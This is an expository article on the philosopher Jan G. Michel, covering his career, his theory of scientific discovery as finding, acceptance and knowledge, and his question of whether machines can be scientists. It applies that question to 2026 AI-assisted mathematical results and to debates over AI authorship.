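# Jan G. Michel: career, work on scientific discovery, and the path to AI speech acts

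## Education, academic posts and early books

Jan Guido Michel, who publishes as Jan G. Michel, is a German philosopher who works mainly on scientific discovery. He is a Privatdozent at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, which means he has the right to teach there without holding a professorship, and he was interim chair of natural philosophy and philosophy of science at the University of Bonn in 2025–2026. On the University of Bonn's page *PD Dr. Jan Guido Michel*, he describes his central project as an epistemology, or theory of knowledge, of discovery. It traces how something new first becomes available, how people communicate about it, and how it eventually becomes part of established knowledge. He says a recurring question is how artificial systems might come to take part in this process.

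Michel's emphasis is a little different on Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's page *Jan G. Michel*, where he lists philosophy of mind first among his fields. As an example of his interests, he gives the question of whether machines can perform speech acts, such as promising or warning. He started in philosophy of mind, and most of his early books belong to that field.

### Posts from 2005 to 2026

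Michel studied at the University of Münster, where he completed an M.A. in philosophy, English philology and pedagogy in 2005. That year he also completed the First State Examination in philosophy and English, the degree that future German schoolteachers take. He received his doctorate in philosophy, with a minor in physics, in 2010 with the top grade, summa cum laude. He held a research post at Münster's Center for Philosophy of Science from 2009 to 2011 and stayed on in the philosophy department until 2017.

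From 2017 to 2021 Michel was a research fellow at Ruhr University Bochum, in an Emmy Noether group on whether theology can be a science. The Emmy Noether programme belongs to the German Research Foundation (DFG), Germany's main public funder of research, and pays for early-career researchers to lead their own groups. Benedikt Göcke, listed at the Faculty of Catholic Theology in the DFG's record *Professor Dr. Benedikt Göcke*, led this one. According to the DFG's project record *A scientific theology?!*, the group ran from 2016 to 2023 and dealt with arguments against a scientific Catholic theology, some from the philosophy of science and some from naturalism, roughly the view that nothing exists beyond the nature that the sciences study. The group planned to sort and evaluate those arguments while developing a Catholic philosophy of science that could answer them. Göcke told the university's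 magazine, Rubin, in *Der Streit um Gott* (2018) that some people find it perfectly clear that theology is a science and others that it is not.

Göcke explains what a philosopher of mind and language contributed to the group in *A Scientific Theology?!*, an article in the magazine *EU Research*. The Vienna Circle, philosophers active in the 1920s and 1930s, had wanted to build science up without any metaphysical assumptions. In Göcke's view, later debate showed that this is not how science progresses or how discoveries come about, so the group needed to know how they do. It drew on Michel, who was developing a theory of the structure of scientific discoveries, using a new species in biology and a new particle in physics as examples. There is probably a second connection, though Göcke does not make it. Deciding whether theology is a science requires a way of telling science from non-science,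 and Michel proposed one in 2020, in a volume that Göcke co-edited.

So the work on discovery was under way in Bochum by the time of that article. Neither Michel's CV nor Göcke's account includes a reason for his move from the philosophy of mind to discovery. The work on machines is linked to the same project, which Michel and the philosopher Mitchell Green acknowledge by its DFG number, 295845819, in their 2022 paper on machine speech. Michel had spent part of 2018 as a visiting scholar at the University of Connecticut, Green's university.

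Michel next held an interim professorship in the philosophy of mind and cognition at Düsseldorf in 2021–2022 and an interim chair of theoretical philosophy there in 2023. In 2024 Michel completed a habilitation at Düsseldorf with a thesis entitled *Discovery, Language, and Machines*. The habilitation is a German qualification above the doctorate that entitles the holder to teach independently at a university. To earn it, a candidate submits a second major piece of research, which the faculty examines. It was long the normal route to a professorship, but it does not come with one. A scholar who has it and teaches without a chair may use the title Privatdozent, the "PD" in front of Michel's name, which brings no salary by itself.

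An interim chair is a temporary appointment to do a professor's work while the professor is away or the post is vacant. At Bonn, Michel stood in for Dennis Lehmkuhl, who holds the chair and was on research leave until 31 July 2026, according to the university's page *Prof. Dr. Dennis Lehmkuhl*. Michel's CV lists no newer appointment and marks only the Düsseldorf position as continuing to the present.

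### The thesis and the volumes on the mind

Michel published his doctoral thesis as a book in 2011, titled *Der qualitative Charakter bewusster Erlebnisse* (The Qualitative Character of Conscious Experiences). In it, he considers how to describe, explain or understand what an experience is like for the person who has it. The example in the abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers and their writings, is the smell of a rose.

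When a person smells a rose, molecules from it reach receptors in the nose, the receptors send signals to the brain, and the person says "rose". Science can explain each of these events in physical terms, or can reasonably expect to. Because such explanations have worked so well elsewhere, it is plausible that everything has a physical explanation, including conscious experience. This is the appeal of physicalism, the view that everything that exists is ultimately physical. But a complete list of the events in the nose and brain still seems to leave out how the rose smells. A physicalist therefore has to show that the list already includes the smell, that there is no such extra thing to explain, or that "physical" covers more than people usually suppose.

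Michel has written on versions of all of these. In a 2010 article, he re-examines the identity theory, which holds that mental states are processes in the brain, as Moritz Schlick and Herbert Feigl formulated it. In a later handbook chapter, he discusses that theory alongside eliminativism, the view that some of the mental states people ordinarily talk about do not exist. He also wrote a short chapter in 2009, "Überlegungen zu einem panpsychistischen Physikalismus" (Reflections on a Panpsychist Physicalism). Panpsychism is the view that something mental, however faint, belongs to the basic stuff of the world. A panpsychist physicalism would count this mental element as physical, so the world would still be wholly physical.

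That chapter appeared in the first book Michel edited, which was also his first with artificial intelligence in the title. The 281-page volume, *Physikalismus, Willensfreiheit, Künstliche Intelligenz* (Physicalism, Free Will, Artificial Intelligence) (Backmann and Michel 2009), collects conference papers. Each of the three themes has three original papers, by researchers from different disciplines, and one critical comment. The publisher's synopsis, as reproduced by the bookseller Blackwell's, lists the questions about AI: whether machines can think, whether humans differ from machines, whether computers are mentally superior to us, whether machine intelligence is a model for human cognition, and what scientific use AI might have. One four-page contribution, *Werden uns Maschinen überlegen sein?* (2009) (Will Machines Be Superior to Us?), raises the question of superiority in its title.

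The volume shows that Michel was already dealing with AI as an editor in 2009, thirteen years before the paper with Green, but his own chapter was on physicalism. The list does not include the question he and Green later took up, whether a machine can mean something or do something by speaking. The question about scientific use comes closest to his later interests, though a machine can be useful to scientists without being a scientist itself.

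Michel also co-edited two volumes about the mind. *Die Suche nach dem Geist* (The Search for the Mind, 2013), edited with the physicist Gernot Münster, covers the questions of Michel's thesis more broadly: what distinguishes the mental, whether physics can explain it, and how a mind could cause actions. Michel contributed a case study on arguing with thought experiments. *Ist der Geist im Kopf?* (Is the Mind in the Head?, 2016), edited with Kim Boström and Michael Pohl, is about the extended mind thesis. Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998 that a cognitive system can include non-biological parts. Their best-known example is a man with memory loss who writes everything down in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memories. They concluded that the notebook is part of his mind.

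In his chapter in the volume, Michel asks what "mind" means in this debate. He returned to the question in a 2018 essay on transhumanism, the position that people can use technology to go beyond their present physical and mental limits. According to the English abstract on PhilPeople, he argues that the debate's central concept is cognition, despite the name of the thesis, and that cognition is what can be extended. If he is right, the notebook could be part of how the man remembers without being part of his mind in any richer sense.

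Michel and Oliver Scholz also edited the selected papers of the philosopher Rosemarie Rheinwald (1948–2009), published in 2012. The papers range from logical paradoxes and causation to free will.

### John Searle and the idea of a speech act

The early work most relevant to machine speech is about the American philosopher John Searle. Niemann, in *Searles Welten*, counts him among the best-known and most influential theorists of language of the twentieth century. Searle came to Münster for a lecture series in which students and younger philosophers present criticism and the guest answers it. *John R. Searle* (Franken, Karakus and Michel, 2010) documents the event with eleven critical papers, Searle's replies, and a new essay by Searle on his philosophy as a whole. Searle called Münster "probably unique among contemporary universities" for the level of philosophy its students produced.

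Michel co-wrote two of the eleven papers. One is a typology of Searle's biological naturalism, the view that consciousness is a real biological feature that brain processes produce, much as digestion is a feature of the stomach. The other, "51 Years on: Searle on Proper Names Revisited", returns to a 1958 article in which Searle tied a name to a loose bundle of descriptions, so that "Aristotle" refers to whoever fits enough of what people believe about Aristotle. Searle replied to both papers in the same book. A year later Michel and Michael Kober published *John Searle* (2011), a German-language introduction to Searle's philosophy of language and of mind, his theory of action and his social philosophy.

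Searle made his name with his work on speech acts in the book *Speech Acts* (1969), which built on the work of the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin. Suppose Anna says to Ben, "I promise to return your book by Friday." She has produced sounds that form a meaningful English sentence, but she has also made a promise, which puts her under an obligation to Ben that she didn't have before she spoke.

A speech act, or in Austin's term an illocutionary act, is an act that a speaker can perform by saying, and meaning, that she is performing it. Promising, asserting and warning are speech acts in this sense, but persuading is not, because a speaker can say "I hereby persuade you" and mean it without persuading anyone. Merely speaking, which people can do in their sleep, doesn't qualify either. Because the speaker must mean what she says, an actor who says "I promise" on stage has not made a promise.

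Searle then asked what a successful promise requires. The sentence must be about something the speaker will do in the future. The hearer must want it done, and it should not be obvious that the speaker would have done it anyway. A sincere speaker intends to do it. Most important for Searle, the utterance must count as taking on an obligation, which it can do even when the speaker is insincere. If Anna promises to return the book without intending to, she has still made a promise, and Ben can hold her to it. Wording alone does not make an utterance a promise, since "I'll be there on Friday" can also be a prediction or a threat, depending on who says it to whom and what they mean by it.

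All this requires a speaker who can mean something, intend something and be bound by what she says. Searle opposed the idea that computers could mean anything. In his "Chinese room" thought experiment of 1980, he argued that running a program is not enough to understand a language. A philosopher who learned about speech acts from Searle would not have got from him the idea that machines might perform them.

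### From names to discoveries, and the editorial posts

After the paper on proper names, Michel and colleagues wrote about Philip Kitcher's account of kind terms (2013), which are words such as "gold" or "tiger", and Philip Pettit's theory of reference (2016). Kitcher and Pettit each replied. In a 2015 chapter, Michel criticised a modern defence of descriptivism, the family of views that includes Searle's account of "Aristotle". Saul Kripke had objected to descriptivism that Aristotle would still have been Aristotle if he had died in infancy and done none of the things people associate with him. The modern defence is meant to avoid this objection by giving each expression two kinds of meaning, but Michel argues that Kripke's objections still leave it with a fundamental problem.

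Biologists also have to settle how words attach to things when they name a new species, and by 2019 Michel had brought the study of language and of species discovery together. That year he guest-edited "Sources of Meaning", a special issue of the journal *Grazer Philosophische Studien*, and published his article on how species are discovered in the same journal. He later edited books on making scientific discoveries (2022) and, with Green, on the philosopher William Lycan (2025).

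Michel has been an associate editor of *Philosophia*, a general philosophy journal, since 2022. Its publisher, Springer Nature, gave him an award for his editing in both 2025 and 2026. He guest-edited a 2026 special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on artificial researchers and scientific discoveries, and that year he and Samantha Copeland started a book series, *Chance and Discovery*, at De Gruyter. Since 2024 he has sat on the advisory board of the journal *Philosophy of AI*, for which he, Green and Guido Löhr are preparing a special issue on language and AI.

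## How a species is discovered, and the theory built on it

The earliest paper on discovery in Michel's list of publications, *How Are Species Discovered?* (Michel, 2019), examines how biologists discover species new to science. Michel argues that the process belongs partly to nature and partly to human institutions, and that declarative speech acts play a central role in it.

Michel uses three fictional cases to make readers more alert to what the concept of discovery covers. He then examines a real case, the discovery of a deep-sea anglerfish, to identify the main steps. These fish live in the dark, often many hundreds of metres down, and the females of most species carry a lure on a stalk above the mouth.

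An example Michel invented later gives an idea of the distinction he is after. In *Finden – Akzeptieren – Wissen* (Finding, Accepting, Knowing), a short 2024 article for the newspaper *Politik & Kultur*, he asks readers to imagine finding beetles of an unknown species in a botanical garden. However exciting that is, he writes, it is at first only a private discovery.

### What a name adds to a fish

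To describe the human side of the process, the 2019 paper draws on John Searle's account of institutional reality. Some facts don't depend on what anyone thinks. A twenty-dollar bill, for example, would contain cotton even if nobody knew it did. But it is worth twenty dollars only because people collectively accept that it is, so its value is an institutional fact. Searle gave such facts the general form "X counts as Y in context C." This piece of paper (X) counts as twenty dollars (Y) in the American economy (C). That status gives the bill powers beyond its physical properties, such as the power to settle a debt. Acceptance in this sense doesn't require approval, since people who despise money can still spend it.

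People often create institutional facts by speaking. A declarative speech act makes something the case by declaring it to be the case. When the chair of a meeting says "The meeting is closed", it is closed, provided she has the authority to close it. Searle explained what is special about declarations in terms of how words and world are supposed to match. An assertion is supposed to fit the world, and is false if it doesn't. With an order or a promise, somebody is supposed to change the world to fit the words. A declaration works in both directions, because the chair's words describe the meeting as closed and thereby close it.

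Suppose a research ship catches an anglerfish of a species nobody has described. Catching the fish doesn't change its lure, teeth or ancestry, and its species already existed. But biologists have no name for the species and no agreed specimen to compare later catches with.

A curator explains on the Santa Barbara Museum of Natural History's *Who gets to name an unknown species?* page that somebody has to describe a new species after it is found, and that finding it does not automatically bring glory. Describing a species means establishing in the scientific literature that it is new. Anyone competent may do this without a licence. The biologist Danny Haelewaters notes on his website that the description rests on a single specimen, the holotype.

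The holotype fits Searle's formula well. This fish in this jar counts, in zoology, as the specimen that fixes what the name applies to. Neither its physical features nor its capture gives it that role. Once the description is published, the name also constrains people who had no part in choosing it. If a zoologist later describes the same species under another name, the older name normally takes precedence. If the first description mixed up two species, the name stays with the species to which the holotype belongs.

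In 1966, before Michel's paper, the biologist Michael Ghiselin compared naming a species to christening a child. Searle's theory adds an explanation of how a christening can bind people who weren't there.

Declaring a name is not enough to discover a species. The description also asserts that the fish differs from all its known relatives, and that assertion can be false. If it is, the fish has acquired a second, redundant name and nobody has discovered a species.

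It is less clear that a discovery needs one. If a specialist compared the fish with every known relative, correctly concluded that it was new, and died before publishing, many people would say that she had discovered the species. Michel could reply that she had made a private discovery, like that of the beetle in the garden. That reply is consistent, but it will persuade only someone who already thinks of scientific discovery as a public achievement.

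In a review of *Making Scientific Discoveries*, the next volume Michel edited, Christian Weidemann (2022) raises new objections to an institutional theory of discovery that he attributes to Michel and other contributors. Weidemann worked in the Catholic theology faculty at Bochum, as did Benedikt Göcke, whose research group had employed Michel.

### Finding, acceptance and knowledge

In "Toward a Philosophy of Scientific Discovery", a 45-page chapter in that volume, Michel moves from species to scientific discoveries in general. He holds that they share an underlying structure, and he separates the features every discovery must have from those that many happen to have. The second group includes eureka moments, serendipity (finding something valuable without looking for it), joint discoveries and special funding. For example, an anglerfish can turn up in a routine survey, and one specialist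 can gradually work out over several months that it is a new species.

Three features are indispensable, in his view: finding, acceptance and knowledge. They form a path, which starts with a finding and ends in knowledge.

The 2024 article summarizes the theory. People can discover a species, a chemical reaction, a physical fact, a mathematical structure or a historical artefact. A private discovery becomes a scientific one only when the scientific community accepts it by checking, publishing and discussing it. Michel treats a name as both a sign of this acceptance and a tool. A name lets researchers talk precisely about what they have found, gives the find a place in a system of knowledge, and allows the public to join the discussion. Once a discovery is accepted and named, it is part of collective knowledge, and later research can start from it.

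For the anglerfish, the finding occurs when someone recognises that the specimen is new. Acceptance follows as other specialists examine the evidence, a journal publishes the description, and researchers begin to use the name and holotype. The species counts as knowledge once it enters the catalogues and identification keys. The next person to catch a strange anglerfish will compare it with this one, which can lead to another discovery.

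Michel also uses the Higgs boson as an example, but it fits less well. Physicists were using that name decades before experiments at CERN detected the particle in 2012, so the naming can't have been what turned the finding into a discovery. Zoology's rules tie a new name to a published description, whereas physicists can name a particle they have only predicted. The declarations described in the 2019 paper therefore seem to be the form that acceptance takes in biology, and a general theory needs the broader notion of acceptance.

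The whole volume was meant to address scientific discovery in general. In *Making Scientific Discoveries* (2021, though Michel's own list dates it to 2022), researchers from several disciplines consider what people have to do to make a discovery, how scientific names work, and whether discoveries in physics and biology have the same structure. The bookseller Lehmanns lists eleven contributors, including the astrophysicist Mario Livio, the physicist Gernot Münster, Mitchell Green and Michel.

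The book uses "science" in the broad sense of the German *Wissenschaft*, which includes areas of the humanities, as Michel (2021) explicitly says in *Making Scientific Discoveries. Editor's Introduction*. So one can also ask whether theologians make discoveries. This question mattered to the Bochum group, and it is closely related to the discoverability criterion, Michel's 2020 proposal for distinguishing science from non-science.

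### Did philosophers neglect discovery for 150 years?

In his chapter, Michel claims that there has been no systematic philosophy of scientific discovery worthy of the name for over 150 years. On his Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf page, he describes the subject as "a whole new field of research".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* supports part of this. In 1840 the English philosopher William Whewell divided discovery into having a "happy thought", binding known facts together under a new idea, and testing the result. Whewell died shortly before the early 1870s, which is 150 years before Michel's chapter, so he may well be the last philosopher who meets Michel's standard. Most twentieth-century philosophers used a narrower notion of discovery. Many also separated having an idea from justifying it, and left the study of how people have ideas to psychology.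 Karl Popper held that how a new idea occurs to someone is irrelevant to the logical analysis of scientific knowledge. This view dominated for decades, and philosophical interest in discovery began to grow again only in the 1970s.

But a good deal of work from the same history counts against Michel's claim. In the early twentieth century, John Dewey and other pragmatists wrote about the reasoning that leads to new ideas. In 1958 Norwood Russell Hanson argued that scientists reason from a surprising fact to the kind of hypothesis that would explain it, and that this reasoning has its own logic. In 1962 Thomas Kuhn analysed discovery as an extended process that begins when something violates scientists' expectations. He pointed out that oxygen was undiscovered before 1774 and discovered by 1777, though no single act in between was the discovery. Herbert Simon and colleagues later wrote computer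 programs that searched data for regularities, and one of them, BACON, reproduced Kepler's third law of planetary motion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes discovery as once again "a thriving field of philosophical study", and Michel's own volume is part of that field.

Much of this work, however, deals more with how scientists arrive at hypotheses than with what makes something a discovery. In *The Change-Driver Account of Scientific Discovery*, Duerr and Mills (2025) cite Michel's chapter and agree that philosophers have paid very little attention to the notion of discovery. They find the same fault in the encyclopedia entry, but they also review four existing models before offering their own. Robert Hudson's 2001 model, one of the four, requires the discoverer to have a description good enough to identify the object, to show materially that something satisfies it, to be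 first, and to be right. The 150-year claim is therefore too strong. It is fairer to say that philosophers have seldom made the concept of discovery itself their subject.

Michel's chapter gives three arguments that a philosophy of discovery is important. Weidemann agrees that the neglect of discovery is regrettable, but he criticises the editor's "official" arguments for moving discovery to the centre of the philosophy of science.

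Michel argues in a 2024 article that solving global problems such as plastic pollution takes scientific progress, that progress is growth in knowledge, and that this growth requires discoveries. His example is *Ideonella sakaiensis*, a plastic-eating bacterium that researchers came across at a Japanese recycling plant. If people understood discoveries better, he argues, they could design policies that produce more of them. This last step needs more support than the others, because a research funder could learn that every discovery involves finding, acceptance and knowledge and still not know which laboratory to fund.

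### Discovery as a solved or newly posed problem

Duerr and Mills define a discovery as a result that has significantly advanced its field by solving or posing a well-defined problem. The result must be sufficiently justified, and it must extend, deepen or correct existing knowledge, or add something unprecedented.

On their account, a new species can count as a discovery. They give spotting a new bug species as an example of extending knowledge. But they deny that a whole taxonomy, such as Linnaeus's classification of organisms, is a discovery, because it orders a given array of items without solving a problem of the kind they have in mind. Naming is not among their conditions, so a well-documented but unnamed anglerfish could meet them, while on Michel's 2019 account an important part of the process would still be missing.

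The two accounts also treat minor finds differently. For Duerr and Mills, whether such a find counts as a discovery depends partly on how detailed the history is. A general history of astronomy would pass over an unremarkable object beyond Neptune, while a specialist's history might count it as a small discovery. Michel's three features include no test of importance, so biologists who have found, accepted and come to know an unremarkable anglerfish have discovered it.

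The accounts agree more closely about mistakes. In 2014 the BICEP2 telescope team announced patterns that seemed to confirm an important prediction about the early universe. Commentators hailed a dramatic discovery, but the signal soon turned out to come from dust in the Milky Way. For Duerr and Mills, such a result lacks the necessary justification. On Michel's account, it gained some acceptance but never became knowledge, assuming that knowledge must be true. Without the third feature, a sufficiently popular error would count as a discovery.

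### Work on findings in 2026

By 2026 Michel was examining the individual stages more closely. From 16 to 18 March he hosted a workshop in Bonn on the first stage and how it leads to the others, and was one of its ten speakers. The programme and abstracts are on the University of Bonn's *On Finding* (2026) page. He is also guest-editing a collection of the same title for the journal *Synthese*, and the University of Bonn's *Jan Michel* page lists two books on the philosophy of scientific discovery as in preparation.

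Kim Boström's talk dealt with why William Herschel gets credit for discovering a planet and Galileo does not, although both misidentified the planet they saw. Galileo recorded Neptune's position in 1612–13 but took it for a star, and Herschel took Uranus for a comet when he saw it in 1781. The proposed explanation is that Galileo merely encountered Neptune, because he put it in a category he already had. A finding requires someone to treat the thing as an open question within an inquiry, and a discovery requires the public to settle on the result.

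A technician who labels the anglerfish as a familiar species and shelves it is in Galileo's position. The finding may come thirty years later, when somebody takes down the jar and wonders about the lure. Even then, she needs other specimens to compare it with. Michael Ohl, of the natural history museum in Berlin, argued that collecting in series lets researchers see regularities and notice departures from them.

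So it may be hard to say who found the fish. Michel addressed this problem in his talk "Finding Partners", which covered the different roles people or other agents can play in a finding and how to identify those who count as partners in it. Samantha Copeland, his co-editor on the *Chance and Discovery* series and a philosopher at Delft who works on serendipity, spoke about how to recognise rationally that something might be worth pursuing before its value is known. Under Michel's theory, discoveries don't require lucky accidents, though such accidents may still be common and interesting.

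A finding can also fail to become a discovery. Nurida Boddenberg's example was the 750 GeV diphoton excess, a pattern in data from the Large Hadron Collider that looked for a time like a sign of something new.

For the later stages, the Polish philosopher Maciej Witek drew on Austin's work on speech acts. In *Uptake and Endorsement in Scientific Discovery* (2026), Witek considers reports of the form "That insect is a beetle". Depending on context, such a sentence can be one of four kinds of assertion: calling, describing, exemplifying or classing. In an unpublished paper, he and Michel argue that describings and classings typically report findings guided by existing theory, while callings and exemplifyings can report findings that change the theory. Since 2019, the focus has widened from the declaration that names a species to include the assertions that report a finding.

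Witek then distinguishes two responses to a report, uptake and endorsement. Uptake is Austin's term for the hearer's recognition of what the speaker is doing, in this case reporting a finding. Endorsement is agreement with what the report says. Witek proposes that what Michel calls acceptance corresponds to uptake, and that knowledge requires endorsement. On this reading, specialists could accept the anglerfish paper as a proper report of a new species while doubting that the species is new.

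This kind of acceptance is weaker than the word suggests, and weaker than the checking and discussion in Michel's 2024 article. But it keeps the second and third stages separate. If acceptance already meant agreement, it would be unclear what the community still had to do before the finding became knowledge.

Michel himself used the term "uptake" in a lecture at Leiden on 26 June. According to the announcement, Leiden University's *The Communicative Life of Scientific Findings* (2026), he counts peer review and editorial assessment among the forms of "institutionally mediated uptake" through which findings gain acceptance. Peer review seems to fall between Witek's two responses. A referee has to recognise that the anglerfish paper reports a new species and also judge whether the evidence is good enough to publish. But she can recommend publication without being convinced that the fish is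 new, and leave other specialists to decide.

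## Whether a machine could be a scientist

In 2020, a year after his paper on species, Michel took up the question in the title of his chapter "Could Machines Replace Human Scientists?" He thought people had neglected it in their debates about digitalization. In the abstract on PhilPeople, he says that an intelligible answer depends on what makes someone a scientist.

The detour is reasonable. If a program can identify an anglerfish from a photograph faster and more reliably than any specialist, it can certainly take over part of the specialist's work. Whether it could replace her as a scientist depends on what else a scientist has to do, which can't be determined by testing the program.

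### From machines to the boundary of science

If a scientist is someone who does science, we still have to say what counts as science. Philosophers call this the demarcation problem. Karl Popper's well-known answer was that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it. Larry Laudan objected in 1983 that this lets in too much. Flat-earthers, for instance, make a claim that observation can refute and has refuted.

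Michel argues that an essential feature of science is probably that people can make scientific discoveries in it. He then analyses a real discovery, argues that discovery processes share a general structure, and proposes his discoverability criterion, by which science differs from non-science in that people can make scientific discoveries in it. From this he develops what he calls his master argument, which is meant to help readers see what has to be true for machines to replace human scientists. He ends the chapter by answering the question in its title, but the abstract does not give his answer.

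The criterion requires only that discoveries be possible. A biologist who trawls for a year and catches only familiar fish has still done science, because she could have caught an unfamiliar one. A new field can also be a science before anyone in it has discovered anything. To defend theology as a science by this criterion, the theologians in Bochum would have to show that theologians can make discoveries, which on Michel's account means that they can come to know something new.

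But even if every science allows for discoveries, not everything that allows for discoveries has to be a science. Suppose a detective finds out who committed a murder, a court accepts her evidence, and afterwards people know who did it. This case has the three features Michel requires, which are finding, acceptance and knowledge, but nobody would call the trial science. Michel can answer that a scientific discovery needs the acceptance of scientists, not of a court. But then one must already know which communities are scientific, which is what the criterion was supposed to settle.

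The gap matters less for the question about machines. Nobody disputes that biology is a science, so one can set aside the borderline cases and ask what a machine would have to do in biology to be a scientist. Many biologists never discover a species but are still scientists, because they repeat other people's measurements or look after collections. Requiring a scientist to have made a discovery would therefore be too strict. But if any contribution to a discovery were enough, the camera on a research ship would also count as a scientist.

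"Replace" is also ambiguous. A machine could replace one biologist in a community of humans who still referee papers and name species. Replacing all of them would be much harder, because the machines would have to accept each other's findings and name species themselves, and on Michel's 2019 account naming requires declarative speech acts. Whether a machine could be a scientist is therefore partly a question about machine speech.

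### The thesis, the conference and the special issue

Michel returned to the subject in his habilitation thesis, *Discovery, Language, and Machines*, which PhilPeople dates to 2023. In it he asks what constitutes a scientific discovery, what structure discovery processes have, how language and naming shape scientific progress, and to what extent machines can take part. The last question is milder than the 2020 one, because a machine can take part in a discovery without replacing anyone, and it might manage one stage and fail at another.

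In September 2023 Michel organised a three-day conference in Düsseldorf, which he opened with a talk called "Can Machines Make Scientific Discoveries?" The programme, the University of Düsseldorf's *Artificial Researchers and Scientific Discoveries* (2023), lists narrower questions: whether AI could find something on its own and communicate the results, what creative capabilities it has, and whether it could meet the criteria for authorship or make suggestions for science policy.

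Some of the eleven speakers expressed doubts in their titles. Emily Sullivan asked whether machine learning in science is "Just a Toy", and Kim Boström asked whether artificial intelligence can do "real science". Michael Stuart stated his thesis in his title, "AI Increases Our Understanding but Doesn't Understand". If he is right, and if a scientist has to understand her subject, a machine could teach biologists a great deal about anglerfish without being a scientist. Mitchell Green spoke about genuine meaning in artificial speakers.

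Michel then guest-edited a special issue with the same title, *Artificial Researchers and Scientific Discoveries*. In the announcement, he repeats the aims of the conference almost word for word, including the question whether there could be AI researchers, "and what should that mean?" The second half of that question is the problem from 2020 again, since nobody can say whether AI researchers are possible without an idea of what a researcher is.

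### Discovery without a discoverer's mind

In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman (2025) start by asking what it takes to properly credit someone with a scientific discovery. Their opponent, whom they call the Cognitivist, thinks a discoverer must exercise certain mental capacities, such as competence, awareness of one's own thinking, or an understanding that isn't confined to one domain. The Cognitivist concludes that AI systems cannot be discoverers because they lack these capacities.

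Duede and Friedman reject the requirement. In their view, discovery depends on successfully negotiating an epistemic gap, roughly a gap between what people know and what they are trying to find out. Someone who does this has made a discovery, whatever her state of mind, so on this view people can properly credit AI systems with discoveries. Duede and Friedman argue that their view also fits familiar human cases better.

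At least one case from the history of physics helps them. In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson picked up a faint radio noise that they couldn't get rid of, and for a while they suspected the pigeon droppings in their antenna. Other physicists told them it was probably radiation left over from the early universe. Penzias and Wilson received a Nobel Prize for discovering it. A Cognitivist can point out that the two men were highly competent and knew the noise needed explaining. But they did not understand what they had detected, so discovery can't require that kind of understanding.

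The antenna is a problem for the other side because it was indispensable for getting across the gap, yet nobody credits it with the discovery. "Negotiating" therefore has to mean more than helping to cause the result. One plausible further requirement is that the discoverer tries out routes and abandons those that fail, which a system that searches for a proof can do and an antenna can't.

Michel's account is not obviously Cognitivist, because both the acceptance of a discovery and the knowledge it ends in belong to a community. The difficulty for machines is the finding, if that requires someone to recognise that the thing is new. A machine without this awareness might cross Duede and Friedman's gap and still not have found anything in Michel's sense. The accounts also seem to differ over a machine that solves a problem and saves the solution in a file that nobody opens. The gap may be gone,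 but for Michel this is at most a private discovery, like the beetle in the botanical garden.

### An algorithm from November 2026

A result in computer science makes a good test case. What follows is an application of Michel's scheme and not his own verdict.

Suppose a company wants to connect a hundred towns by cable and knows the price of a cable between any two of them. The cheapest set of cables that connects all the towns is a minimum spanning tree. A simple way to find it is to go through the possible cables from cheapest to most expensive, laying each one unless earlier cables already connect its two towns. But sorting the cables by price takes more and more steps per cable as the network grows. A linear-time algorithm needs at most a fixed number of steps per cable, however large the network is.

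Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that computer scientists had a linear-time algorithm that relied on random choices. The best algorithm without random choices missed linear time only by a factor that grows so slowly that it stays below five for any network anyone could build. Removing that factor was an open problem for decades. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, writes that his wife Dana spent about two years on it.

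On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song presented a solution in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. In a passage that Aaronson quotes, they write that the main ideas "were entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified the work, then simplified and clarified it.

The model has the best claim to the finding. Its ideas answered a question that computer scientists had been asking for decades, so they were part of an inquiry from the start. Comparing the model to Galileo, who merely encountered Neptune because he took it for a star, therefore doesn't undermine its claim.

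The humans have a claim too. Open problems attract many plausible arguments that turn out to be wrong, and somebody had to establish that this one was right. If finding a solution includes recognising it as one, the three authors helped to find it. Michel's idea of partners in a finding suits this case, since he allows for agents other than people. A net that helps a biologist find a fish isn't her partner, but the machine, unlike the net, had the main ideas.

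It is easier to say who reported the finding, because Khanna, Putterman and Song signed the paper and posted it in an online archive for research on computational complexity. They asserted the finding, whether or not a machine can assert anything.

Acceptance began quickly. Aaronson told his readers about the algorithm the next day and described the problem as huge. If acceptance only means recognising that someone has reported a finding, as Witek proposes, Aaronson had already accepted this one. The checking, publishing and discussing that Michel describes in his 2024 article take longer, and here they started with the authors' own verification. So on Michel's scheme, a machine did most of the finding and humans did the rest.

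Machines did more in another result from the same day. Anthropic, and a few hours later OpenAI, released proofs of VP≠VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about the limits of efficient calculation. Both proofs came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step. Aaronson writes that this certifies them to a standard considerably beyond what a journal would normally demand. He also says he understands little of the techniques so far.

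Searle's formula for institutional facts suggests that mathematicians, rather than the machine, did the accepting here. A proof that passes Lean (X) counts as an established result (Y) among mathematicians (C) because they collectively treat it that way. Whether the proof is correct does not depend on them. The case still fits awkwardly with Michel's order of stages. On the day of the proof's release, anyone who trusted Lean could know that the conjecture was true, before specialists had discussed the proof or understood why it worked.

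### Who signs the paper

The authorship question from the 2023 conference has since become a practical one. Abrishami (2026), in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August. In August, 6% of the preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

Some mathematicians want common rules for using AI. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, calls for action on the challenges AI poses for mathematical research. Sloman (2026), in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, describes the declaration as proposing rules to prevent AI from overpowering humans in mathematics.

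Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that an AI research agent should not be named as an author, because nobody can hold it morally responsible for what it contributes. Pennock also refuses to call such systems scientists. The people who use them have to oversee them, disclose the systems' contributions, and answer questions from other scientists and the public. Khanna, Putterman and Song did at least part of this when they verified the model's work, disclosed its role and put their own names on the paper.

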